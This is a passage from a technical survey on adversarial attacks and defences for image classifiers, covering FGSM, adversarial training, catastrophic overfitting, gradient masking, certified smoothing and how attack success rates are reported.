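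Tramèr and colleagues made a similar comparison between the one-step attack and an iterative attack. On average, the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Images computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for images from the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack produce weaker images, in addition to making the network resist the images the attack produced before.

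They also extended their earlier construction to the maximum norm and used it to count adversarial directions at right angles to one another. For budgets of 10 levels or more, they found no successful direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of the images on the adversarially trained Inception v3. For most of the remaining images they found at least 90, meaning that almost any direction related to the gradient worked. An average over the test set would hide this split.

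A second case comes from Lin and colleagues' work on quantisation, which also covers adversarial training. They trained two Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested each with FGSM at ε = 8 levels, first on images generated using the network itself and then on images generated using a VGG-16. The table gives the accuracies.

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM, direct | FGSM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
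| FGSM | 94.55% | 94.18% | 51.65% |
| FGSM with a random start | 91.61% | 51.65% | 87.39% |

The figure 51.65% appears twice, once for the network trained with a random start under direct FGSM and once for the FGSM-trained network on transferred images. Another table in the same paper supports the first result, listing it as 52% at the same budget. Nothing else in the paper confirms the second, which could be a copying error. If it is correct, FGSM training made the network more vulnerable to transferred images than an ordinary network, which classified 63% of them correctly.

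The direct result is suspicious even without the transferred figure. FGSM at 8 levels lowered the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while a network trained on PGD was only 46% accurate under the same attack. The uncertain cell makes it unclear how vulnerable the FGSM-trained network is.

### Ensemble adversarial training

If a network can lower its training loss by making its own gradient less useful for the attack, one remedy is to compute the adversarial inputs on other networks that its training does not change. Ensemble adversarial training uses a few fixed, pre-trained networks for this. In each batch, Tramèr and colleagues computed the attack either on the network in training or on one of the fixed networks, chosen at random. Because the other networks are fixed, a trainer can compute their gradients in advance. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256.

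| Network and source of training images | Clean | Direct one-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, itself only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

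The method reduced errors on transferred images, including those from networks not used in training. Errors under the direct one-step attack increased, most with three fixed networks. Part of the increase comes from training on fewer images made by that attack. The attack also became more effective, reaching 18% of the iterative attack's loss instead of 7%, so the higher error rate is partly due to the gradient becoming a more accurate guide to increasing the loss.

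Ensemble training did not protect the networks against direct attacks with a random start or several steps, which succeeded about as often as before. The theoretical guarantee also covers only future transfer attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, with 95.3% accuracy on attacked images. FGSM was then the strongest transfer attack in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. Later transfer attacks are far stronger, so the 2017 error rates are a poor guide to error rates under transfer attacks today.

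### Catastrophic overfitting

Adding a random start to the training attack seemed to be a remedy that needed less computation, but early results were mixed. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network to more than 90% accuracy under R+FGSM, but 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 18.0%. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues' random-start network was 43% accurate under PGD at 8 levels, compared with 1% for an ordinary network, but only 11% accurate at 16 levels.

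In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter brought single-step training back into use. They started from a uniformly random point in the box and took a step of 1.25ε, which gave good robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They also described the sudden failure they called catastrophic overfitting, and suggested that the random start prevented it by making the training perturbations more diverse. The random start adds points from the interior of the box to training, whereas FGSM alone uses only the corners.

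Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested both claims. They trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and recorded the failure. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single-step attack had been almost as strong as the iterative one.

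They then trained networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255 and tested each one at its own budget. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and the random start extended this only to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%. Stopping training before the collapse preserves some robustness, but at 16/255 the random-start network still had only 22.2% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for PGD training.

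Researchers tested the diversity explanation by training with ten-step PGD but moving each finished perturbation to a corner of the box. If points in the interior were essential, this should have failed as FGSM training does. It gave 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so interior points were not needed when the attack took several steps to find a good corner.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a uniform start in the box, a step of size α and clipping to ε, they prove that the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

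√d × √(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

where d is the number of input values. At α = 1.25ε this is 0.89 × ε√d, whereas every plain FGSM perturbation has length ε√d (ignoring the limits of the pixel range). The linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, because the leading error term grows with the square of the length.

If length is what matters, FGSM training should also improve with a shorter step and no randomness. With ε = 8/255, the bound corresponds to a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with each version, using early stopping, and measured their accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

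| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 36.4% |
| FGSM, step of 7/255 | 45.4% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 45.6% |

The match between the last two rows is good evidence for the length explanation at this budget. It also shows the remedy's limit, since training only on shorter perturbations does not cover the full box.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

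FGSM finds the worst image in the box if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this condition by comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point in the box. The average cosine similarity between the two fell within one epoch from 0.95 before the collapse to 0.05 after it.

The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

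Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of the following penalty to the FGSM training loss:

Ω = average of [1 − cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y))]

The average covers the training images and uniformly random points η in the box. The penalty is zero if both gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255 and in training runs of up to 200 epochs. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating the gradients themselves.

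This is strong evidence that losing alignment is a necessary part of the collapse on CIFAR-10, because preventing the loss of alignment also prevented the collapse. It does not explain why training moves towards misaligned gradients. On ImageNet at 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10, though the researchers did not repeat these compute-intensive runs with other random seeds.

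### Fixed step sizes

*SORA* varies the step size, plotting FGSM accuracy at many budgets for a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy is high at some budgets, such as 6/255, but drops sharply at 2/255. The network is accurate on images at certain distances along the FGSM direction but fails on images between them, which the paper calls epsilon overfitting. A tester can look for this pattern with single-step attacks alone by checking whether robust accuracy ever rises as ε increases.

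The remedy chooses the step size from the curvature of the loss. Let v be the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the end of a step, divided by the slope at the start. If the loss is linear, v is 1. If the slope has halved, v is 0.5, and a quadratic curve would reach its peak at twice the step just taken. *SORA* therefore sets the largest step for the next batch to

α₀ / (1 − v)

up to a fixed maximum, where α₀ is a base step size and v is a running average. It then draws a random step between zero and this value for each input value. Both slopes come from gradients that training already computes, so the method adds almost no running time.

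The cosine similarity between the same two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it started to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

The sweep over budgets is clear evidence that the collapsed network overfits to particular distances, but it is harder to establish that fixed step sizes make the collapse worse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, a fixed step of 7/255 worked as well as a random start, so varying the step size was unnecessary at that budget. Varying the size is not always enough either, since Kurakin and colleagues drew a random ε for every training image and their network still failed against iterative attacks. The method in *SORA* also adapts the step to the curvature, so this adaptation could contribute as much as the variation to the method's reported success across several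 data sets and architectures.

### Abnormal examples and shortcuts

Runqi Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), collects work from 2023 and 2024 on the training images. An abnormal adversarial example is an attacked image with a lower loss than the clean original, which can happen when FGSM moves a pixel the wrong way. According to the thesis, training on these images distorts the class boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them with a penalty prevented the collapse.

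That result supports a role for abnormal examples in the feedback loop, but they are probably not its first stage. In the run that *SORA* tracked batch by batch, the share of abnormal examples changed later than the gradient alignment did. The thesis also proposes a deeper cause, which is that the network comes to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that defeat the training attack without real robustness. To counter these shortcuts, it proposes perturbing the weights during training.

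In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the shortcut to a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to some of the training images, so that the network later gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the pattern appears. In catastrophic overfitting, the FGSM perturbation would be the trigger and the true class would be the answer. This idea is close to label leaking.

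Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a random start at 16/255. After the collapse, its accuracy was 80.8% on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. They then compared the sign patterns that the attack produced for different classes. These patterns were distinct five epochs into training but overlapped completely after the collapse. They infer that the gradient now runs through a separate pathway in the network that handles only attacked images.

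The overlap is indirect evidence for such a pathway, because gradients that change direction almost at random within the box could also produce patterns that no longer differ by class. It is also unclear how overlapping patterns could trigger particular classes. To look for a component specific to each class, Zhao and colleagues added a training term based on the distance between each sign pattern and a running average for its class. With this term, the network did not collapse, and its final accuracy was 34.0% under ten-step PGD but only 14.8% under the stronger AutoAttack. Influencing these patterns can therefore affect the collapse, but many other penalties also prevent it.

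The backdoor-inspired repairs that Zhao and colleagues tested give mixed support for the analogy. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images restored robustness only briefly before it collapsed again. They also propose penalising weights far from their layer's average, and report that this keeps training stable. The analogy describes a collapsed network's behaviour well, but there is little evidence for a physically separate pathway.

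### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights rather than the images. In a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% between two consecutive checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

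At each checkpoint he also saved a running average of the weights over recent batches. The averaged network kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then measured what happens on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average and w the current weights. Moving from α = 0 to α = 1 after the collapse destroyed 69–77% of the robustness under PGD, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. He concludes that the weights drift along a direction in which the training loss is almost flat, so training has no reason to bring them back.

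The 7.5% change in loss may make the path look flatter than it is. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to spread part of its confidence over the wrong classes. With ten classes, the cross-entropy for such targets cannot fall below about 1.4. If the measured loss includes this minimum and was 1.9, for example, a 7.5% change would be almost a third of the part that training can reduce.

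The theory also fits its main evidence poorly. Pan argues that the running average stays robust because the drift has no consistent direction and averages out. He acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method in which he measured the drift. In that method, the average eventually follows the weights. In all three of his runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. This also suggests something more systematic than random drift, although the shared training schedule could explain the timing.

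His remedy is to monitor accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images and reset the weights to their running average when accuracy falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. In healthy runs, it never fell by more than 6.5 points, while at the start of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6. Raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 lowered one run's final accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.6% to 7.9%, because the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already degraded.

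The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, so Pan uses it with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it, though Pan notes that the true failure rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%. A control that reset the weights at a fixed epoch, without monitoring, rescued one of the failing runs almost as well. This is direct evidence that returning to the average can undo the collapse, whatever caused it.

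### How the remedies compare

Pan compares his results with those he and Yao published in their benchmark of fast methods. The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. For every method, each run is tested using the version of the network that did best on validation images, so a run that collapses late can still have a reasonable score.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
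|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM (larger random start, no clipping to ε) | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| Output penalties and weight reset | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

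The averages don't show how much some methods vary between runs. Random-start training had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and the penalty on abnormal examples had one of 11.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, larger than its mean. This much variation suggests that the penalty does not reliably prevent the collapse. N-FGSM, which just uses more noise, does about as well as GradAlign without the computationally heavy second differentiation.

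Pan's method has the highest score among the single-step methods on all three data sets, but the weight reset contributed only on CIFAR-10. The reset never triggered in the reported runs on the other two data sets, so those gains come from the output penalties, whose strength he tuned separately for each data set. The comparison does not include *SORA* or the weight penalty of Zhao and colleagues.

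A validation check can also miss a collapse. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. In another, accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images stayed at 59% until the end of training, while accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images fell to 25.6%.

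## Testing networks with other defences

Training on a single-step attack can produce a network with a misleading gradient at the input, which is the only gradient the attack uses. Training on an iterative attack makes this much less likely, because that attack recomputes the gradient after every step. Other defences shrink the gradient, randomise it, or check and repair the input. All of them can lower FGSM's success rate, but only some reduce the number of adversarial inputs.

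### Training on iterative attacks

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on adversarial examples generated by PGD with a random start. They used 40 steps of 0.01 within ε = 0.3 for MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 levels within ε = 8 levels for CIFAR-10.

If the loss rises sharply somewhere in the box, PGD can often find that point, and training then lowers the loss there. The loss therefore tends to vary more smoothly within the box, and the gradient at the clean image describes the loss over more of the box. Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that PGD-trained networks have fewer linear regions fits this account. The table gives accuracies for the two trained networks.

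| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| FGSM transferred from a separately trained copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracies under FGSM and the strongest PGD attack differ by 10 points, compared with 38 points for Lin, Gan and Han's ordinary Wide ResNet at the same budget. On MNIST the two accuracies are also close, but FGSM succeeds on about 3% of images and the strongest PGD attack on about 10%, so the single step misses about two-thirds of the vulnerable images.

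With ordinary training, the same MNIST architecture was only 6.4% accurate under FGSM. To check whether PGD was missing images with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD also resists other attacks that use only gradients, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

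*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) limits that conclusion. It compared eight MNIST networks, one of which performed much like Mądry's, with 94.9% accuracy under FGSM and 90.3% under a full set of maximum-norm attacks. Under attacks limited to a Euclidean length of 2, its accuracy was only 13.6%. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy for their network even at a length of 4.5, but they had tested it only with PGD. The later test included an attack that needs no gradients, so gradient masking may explain part of the difference.

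Another of the eight networks had an accuracy of 68.3% under FGSM but 0.4% under all the maximum-norm attacks together. Its accuracy under Euclidean attacks was 69.2%, which suggests that it had been trained to resist those.

PGD training also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues used it to train very small networks, the networks gave the same answer to every image. No attack can change that answer, so attacks have a 0% success rate even though the networks are useless.

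Recent results show a similar gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy for an adversarially trained Wide ResNet with an add-on defence called EMFF. The network's accuracy was 62.3% under FGSM, 53.9% under 20-step PGD and 50.4% under AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses RobustBench leaderboard entries up to 2024, and the highest robust accuracy among them is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which is more demanding than the PGD attack used to measure the 45.8% in 2017, so the gap between the two figures probably understates the progress. The leading network's clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Across all 98 entries, average accuracy is 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under attack.

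### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same size, dividing the logits by a "temperature" T before the softmax. The second network's labels are the first network's confidences on the training images. After training, the second network runs with T = 1.

During training, the second network's logits are divided by T, so they must be about T times larger than usual to reach the same confidence. After training, the division is removed and the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Scaling by that ratio would turn a logit margin of 1.5 between two classes, which gives 82% confidence, into about 125. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient is then zero, as in some binary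 networks.

Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids the softmax. It takes many small steps to minimise

max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

together with a penalty on the size of the change. The constant κ sets how far the target logit must lead, and here it was zero. The table gives success rates for randomly chosen target classes, with each attack free to use whatever perturbation size it needed.

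| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, maximum norm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average ε that Carlini–Wagner needed | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

When the gradient is zero, iterative FGSM fails along with FGSM because none of its steps change the input. The failure of both attacks is therefore not evidence that the network is robust.

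Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. That is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average change from about 3 levels to 6, though 6 is still within the common limit of 8. Their test of the temperature, T, is more convincing. In the original work on distillation, raising T from 1 to 100 on MNIST cut the success rate of an older attack from 91% to 0.5%. With Carlini and Wagner's new attack limited by Euclidean length, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial input they found.

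Dividing the logits by T during the attack restores a usable gradient and makes the older L-BFGS attack work again, but FGSM still fails, for reasons that remain unexplained. Rescaling worked much better on Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks. A tester therefore cannot rule out masking just because rescaling the logits leaves FGSM's success rate unchanged.

Transfer attacks also broke the defence. Carlini and Wagner raised κ so that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified the attacked images with high confidence. At κ = 40, the distilled network also misclassified all of these images. κ = 20 was enough for nearly all attacked images to transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

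### Randomised defences and gradient averaging

A defender can resize the image by a random amount and pad its edges, add random noise, or make random changes inside the network. FGSM may then compute its step using one random draw while the network classifies the perturbed image using another, for which many of the gradient signs may be wrong.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call these stochastic gradients and classify them as a form of gradient masking. They report that several defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on some form of masking, and that attackers circumvented them soon after the acceptance decisions.

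For a fairer test, the tester computes the gradient for k random draws, averages the results and only then takes the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign((∇ₓJ₁ + ∇ₓJ₂ + … + ∇ₓJₖ) / k)

Here Jᵢ is the loss under draw i. The attacker wants an image that raises the average loss over all draws, and the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Averaging the gradients this way is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

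Suppose that each pixel's derivative follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and is independent between draws. Averaging over draws then has the following effect.

| Gradients averaged | Signs that are right on average | Share of the possible predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 85% | 71% |
| 30 | 97% | 93% |

An attack that uses one gradient loses about three-quarters of its predicted gain, although the network is no less sensitive to the right perturbation. PGD loses less because it uses a new draw at each step, which averages out some of the randomness. The tester should also classify each attacked image several times, with a new draw each time, and report the average.

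Randomness can also disrupt an attack that doesn't account for it. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) computed attacks on a network without noise, then made 25 noisy copies of each attacked image and took a majority vote among the network's predictions. The table shows how often the vote restored the right label on CIFAR-10.

| Euclidean length of the noise | FGSM images | Iterative FGSM images |
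|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 57.0% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 13.9% | 15.2% |

The iterative images were easier to repair, probably because they were closer to the originals, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.27 compared with 1.14 for FGSM. FGSM, the weaker attack, therefore looks stronger here, as it did when Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed images. These rates do not measure robustness to an informed attacker, who could average gradients over the noise to find images that still fool the network despite it.

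Some randomised defences barely affect FGSM. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random factor before releasing the confidence scores. This confuses black-box attackers who use the scores to search for a perturbation, and improved robustness to Square Attack by up to 80%. As with Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaling, the predicted label does not change, and anyone with the weights can leave the scaling out when running FGSM.

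Dashtbani and colleagues also broke a deterministic defence that reshapes the scores so that the loss appears to fall where it really rises. Their attack reverses direction after a set number of failed attempts, which raised success rates by more than 35%. A gradient computed through such a defence could make FGSM step the wrong way, so a white-box tester should compute the gradient from the original scores.

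### Certified smoothing

An attack can find adversarial inputs, but failing to find any does not prove that there are none. According to Carlini and Wagner, attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for each image.

A smoothed network answers with the class that an underlying network chooses most often when the image carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. A class with a large enough majority cannot lose it over a short distance. The answer is guaranteed within a Euclidean radius of

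R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the noisy copies and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The defender estimates the shares by running the network many times, which leaves a small, chosen probability that the certificate is wrong.

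With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.32. An FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the guarantee covers only steps up to about 1.5/255. Even if the network classified all of 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.95, enough to cover steps up to 4.4/255. A network can therefore have a valid certificate and still fail at the step size most FGSM tests use.

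FGSM is still useful for checking the code. If an attacked image lies inside the certified radius and the smoothed network's prediction changes, either the implementation is wrong or the rare statistical error has occurred. Outside the radius, the tester needs to average gradients over many noisy copies of the image, because the gradient for a single copy is as unreliable here as it is against any other random defence.

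In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) extended the proof to quantised networks that compute only with whole numbers. Rounding ordinary Gaussian noise would introduce errors that the proof does not cover, so they drew whole-number noise from a discrete version of the distribution. The method was about as accurate as floating-point smoothing and ran four to five times as fast. The guarantee holds even against attacks not yet invented, but only for changes within the certified radius.

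### Detecting and correcting attacked inputs

A detector leaves the network as it is and flags suspicious inputs. Morimoto and colleagues add a correction step that tries to recover the original label by attacking the flagged image again. If the network calls an attacked cat a "dog", the defender computes the gradient for "dog" and moves the image away from that class:

x″ = x′ + t · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y′))

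Here x′ is the attacked image and y′ is the network's wrong answer. The defender increases t until the answer changes, then reports the new answer. This takes one gradient and up to 1,000 forward passes. The method also works with iterative attacks in place of FGSM.

The idea depends on the attacked image lying just across the boundary from its original class. Any change of answer would restore the right label if there were only two classes, but with more, the step has to cross into the right one. A useful control would be to report the network's second choice for the attacked image, which may often be the true label.

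Morimoto and colleagues tested each combination of data set and attack on 1,000 successfully attacked images that the network had originally classified correctly. With untargeted attacks, the method restored 91% to 100% of the correct labels across three image data sets and seven attacks. The next table shows the results of correction with FGSM, including attacks that targeted a class chosen by its rank in the network's original output.

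| Attack on the original image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| FGSM towards the second-ranked class | 99.0% | 95.7% | 91.7% |
| FGSM towards the third-ranked class | 29.9% | 27.0% | 39.0% |
| FGSM towards the fifth-ranked class | 17.2% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| Iterative FGSM towards the fifth-ranked class | 87.1% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

The choice of target class cannot fully explain the failures, because the method still corrected most iterative attacks that targeted the fifth-ranked class. The size of the change to the image is a more likely explanation. On CIFAR-10, FGSM's average Euclidean change was 1.1 for untargeted attacks and 9.2 for attacks targeting the fifth-ranked class, while the iterative attack needed only 0.4 to reach that class. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the two FGSM distances correspond to changing each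 value by about 5 and 42 levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

Much of the correction's success against untargeted attacks therefore comes from testing it on images that have barely crossed the boundary. An attacker who knows about the correction could move further into the wrong class. A change of 42 levels would be conspicuous, but on ImageNet, reaching the fifth-ranked class took only about 15 levels per value for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is within the budget of 16 that many tests use.

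The complete system's accuracy also depends on the detector. Morimoto and colleagues used one that attacks each input and counts the steps needed to change the network's answer, which usually takes fewer steps if the input has already been attacked. In one configuration on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 84.3% of FGSM images and almost all images from iterative attacks. After correction, the system correctly classified 67.6% of the FGSM images and 99.1% of the iterative ones. The correction step moves wrongly flagged clean images away from their correct labels, which limited accuracy on clean images to 85.7%. Another detector raised clean accuracy to 96.4%, but accuracy on FGSM images fell to about 42%.

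A test of a system that detects and corrects adversarial images should measure how many of its final answers are correct. Adding these defences does not change FGSM's success rate on the network alone, and the detection rate does not include failed corrections or damage to clean images.

### Real gains and masked gradients

The table compares each defence's effect on FGSM with the evidence that it actually makes the network more robust. Coarser input rounding can mask the gradient much as distillation does.

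| Defence | Effect on FGSM | Real gain, masked gradient, or both |
|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD | The gradient describes more of the box | Real gain in the norm used for training, possibly with masking in other norms |
| Defensive distillation | The gradient rounds to zero | Masked gradient, with at most a small real gain |
| Random resizing or noise | One gradient gives many wrong signs | Masked gradient; a real gain would have to survive averaging |
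| Certified smoothing | One gradient gives many wrong signs | Both: a proven gain within the radius, and a noisy gradient |
| Detection and correction | The network's gradient does not change | Neither in the network itself; the system can repair images close to a class boundary |

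## Judging a reported success rate

Every adversarial input that FGSM finds proves that the network has a weakness within the budget. When FGSM fails on an image, the tester learns only that one point in the box around that image does not fool the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for defences, since one working attack breaks a defence, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

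### Why FGSM accuracy is an upper bound

A network is truly robust on an image if it classifies every point in the box correctly. No attack can succeed on such an image, FGSM included, so

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under several attacks combined ≤ accuracy under FGSM

where FGSM is one of the combined attacks. The success rate is correspondingly a lower bound on what a perfect attack would achieve. Both bounds require the attacked images to stay within the budget and the valid pixel range, because an error on any other image proves nothing about the box.

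The bound can be very loose, even for a network with no defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy was 91.7% on clean images, 21.9% under FGSM and 0.02% under PGD.

They also made the single step stronger. On images where FGSM had failed, they repeated it with the second most likely class as the target, because the ordinary loss is often so close to zero that its gradient is unreliable. In the backward pass, they replaced the network's ReLU and max-pooling operations with smooth versions. Together these changes reduced accuracy from 21.9% to 5.9%, so a slightly better single-step attack succeeded on almost three-quarters of the images that had resisted plain FGSM.

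### One audit, several percentages

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. FGSM leaves 600 of those 900 correct, and an iterative attack with the same budget leaves 50.

| Measure | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (new errors out of 900) | 33% | 94% |
| New errors out of all 1,000 images | 30% | 85% |
| Error rate (all errors out of 1,000) | 40% | 95% |
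| Robust accuracy | 60% | 5% |

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether the network must classify the clean image correctly for an attack to count. The same FGSM result could therefore be reported as 30%, 33% or 40% without any arithmetic mistake.

The difference still matters in current work. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 56.55% "attack success rate" for PGD against an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The paper breaks this result down into shares of the whole data set, and its rates approach 100% at large budgets. If the rates counted only new errors as a share of all images, they could not exceed the network's clean accuracy, so the figure appears to be an error rate that includes images the network misclassifies without an attack. If the network's clean accuracy were 85%, for example,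 the success rate on correctly classified images would be 49%.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second network classifies 700 of the same 1,000 images correctly and keeps 500 correct under FGSM. The attack's success rate is 29%, lower than the 33% for the original network, but the second network's robust accuracy is also lower, at 50% instead of 60%. The second network looks better by success rate because that measure excludes the 300 images it misclassified before the attack.

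### Sampling error

A different set of test images would give a slightly different success rate. For FGSM in the audit, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 900) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points either way. With only 100 correctly classified images it would be about 9 points. If an attack fails on all of 100 images, its success rate on similar images could still be as high as about 3%.

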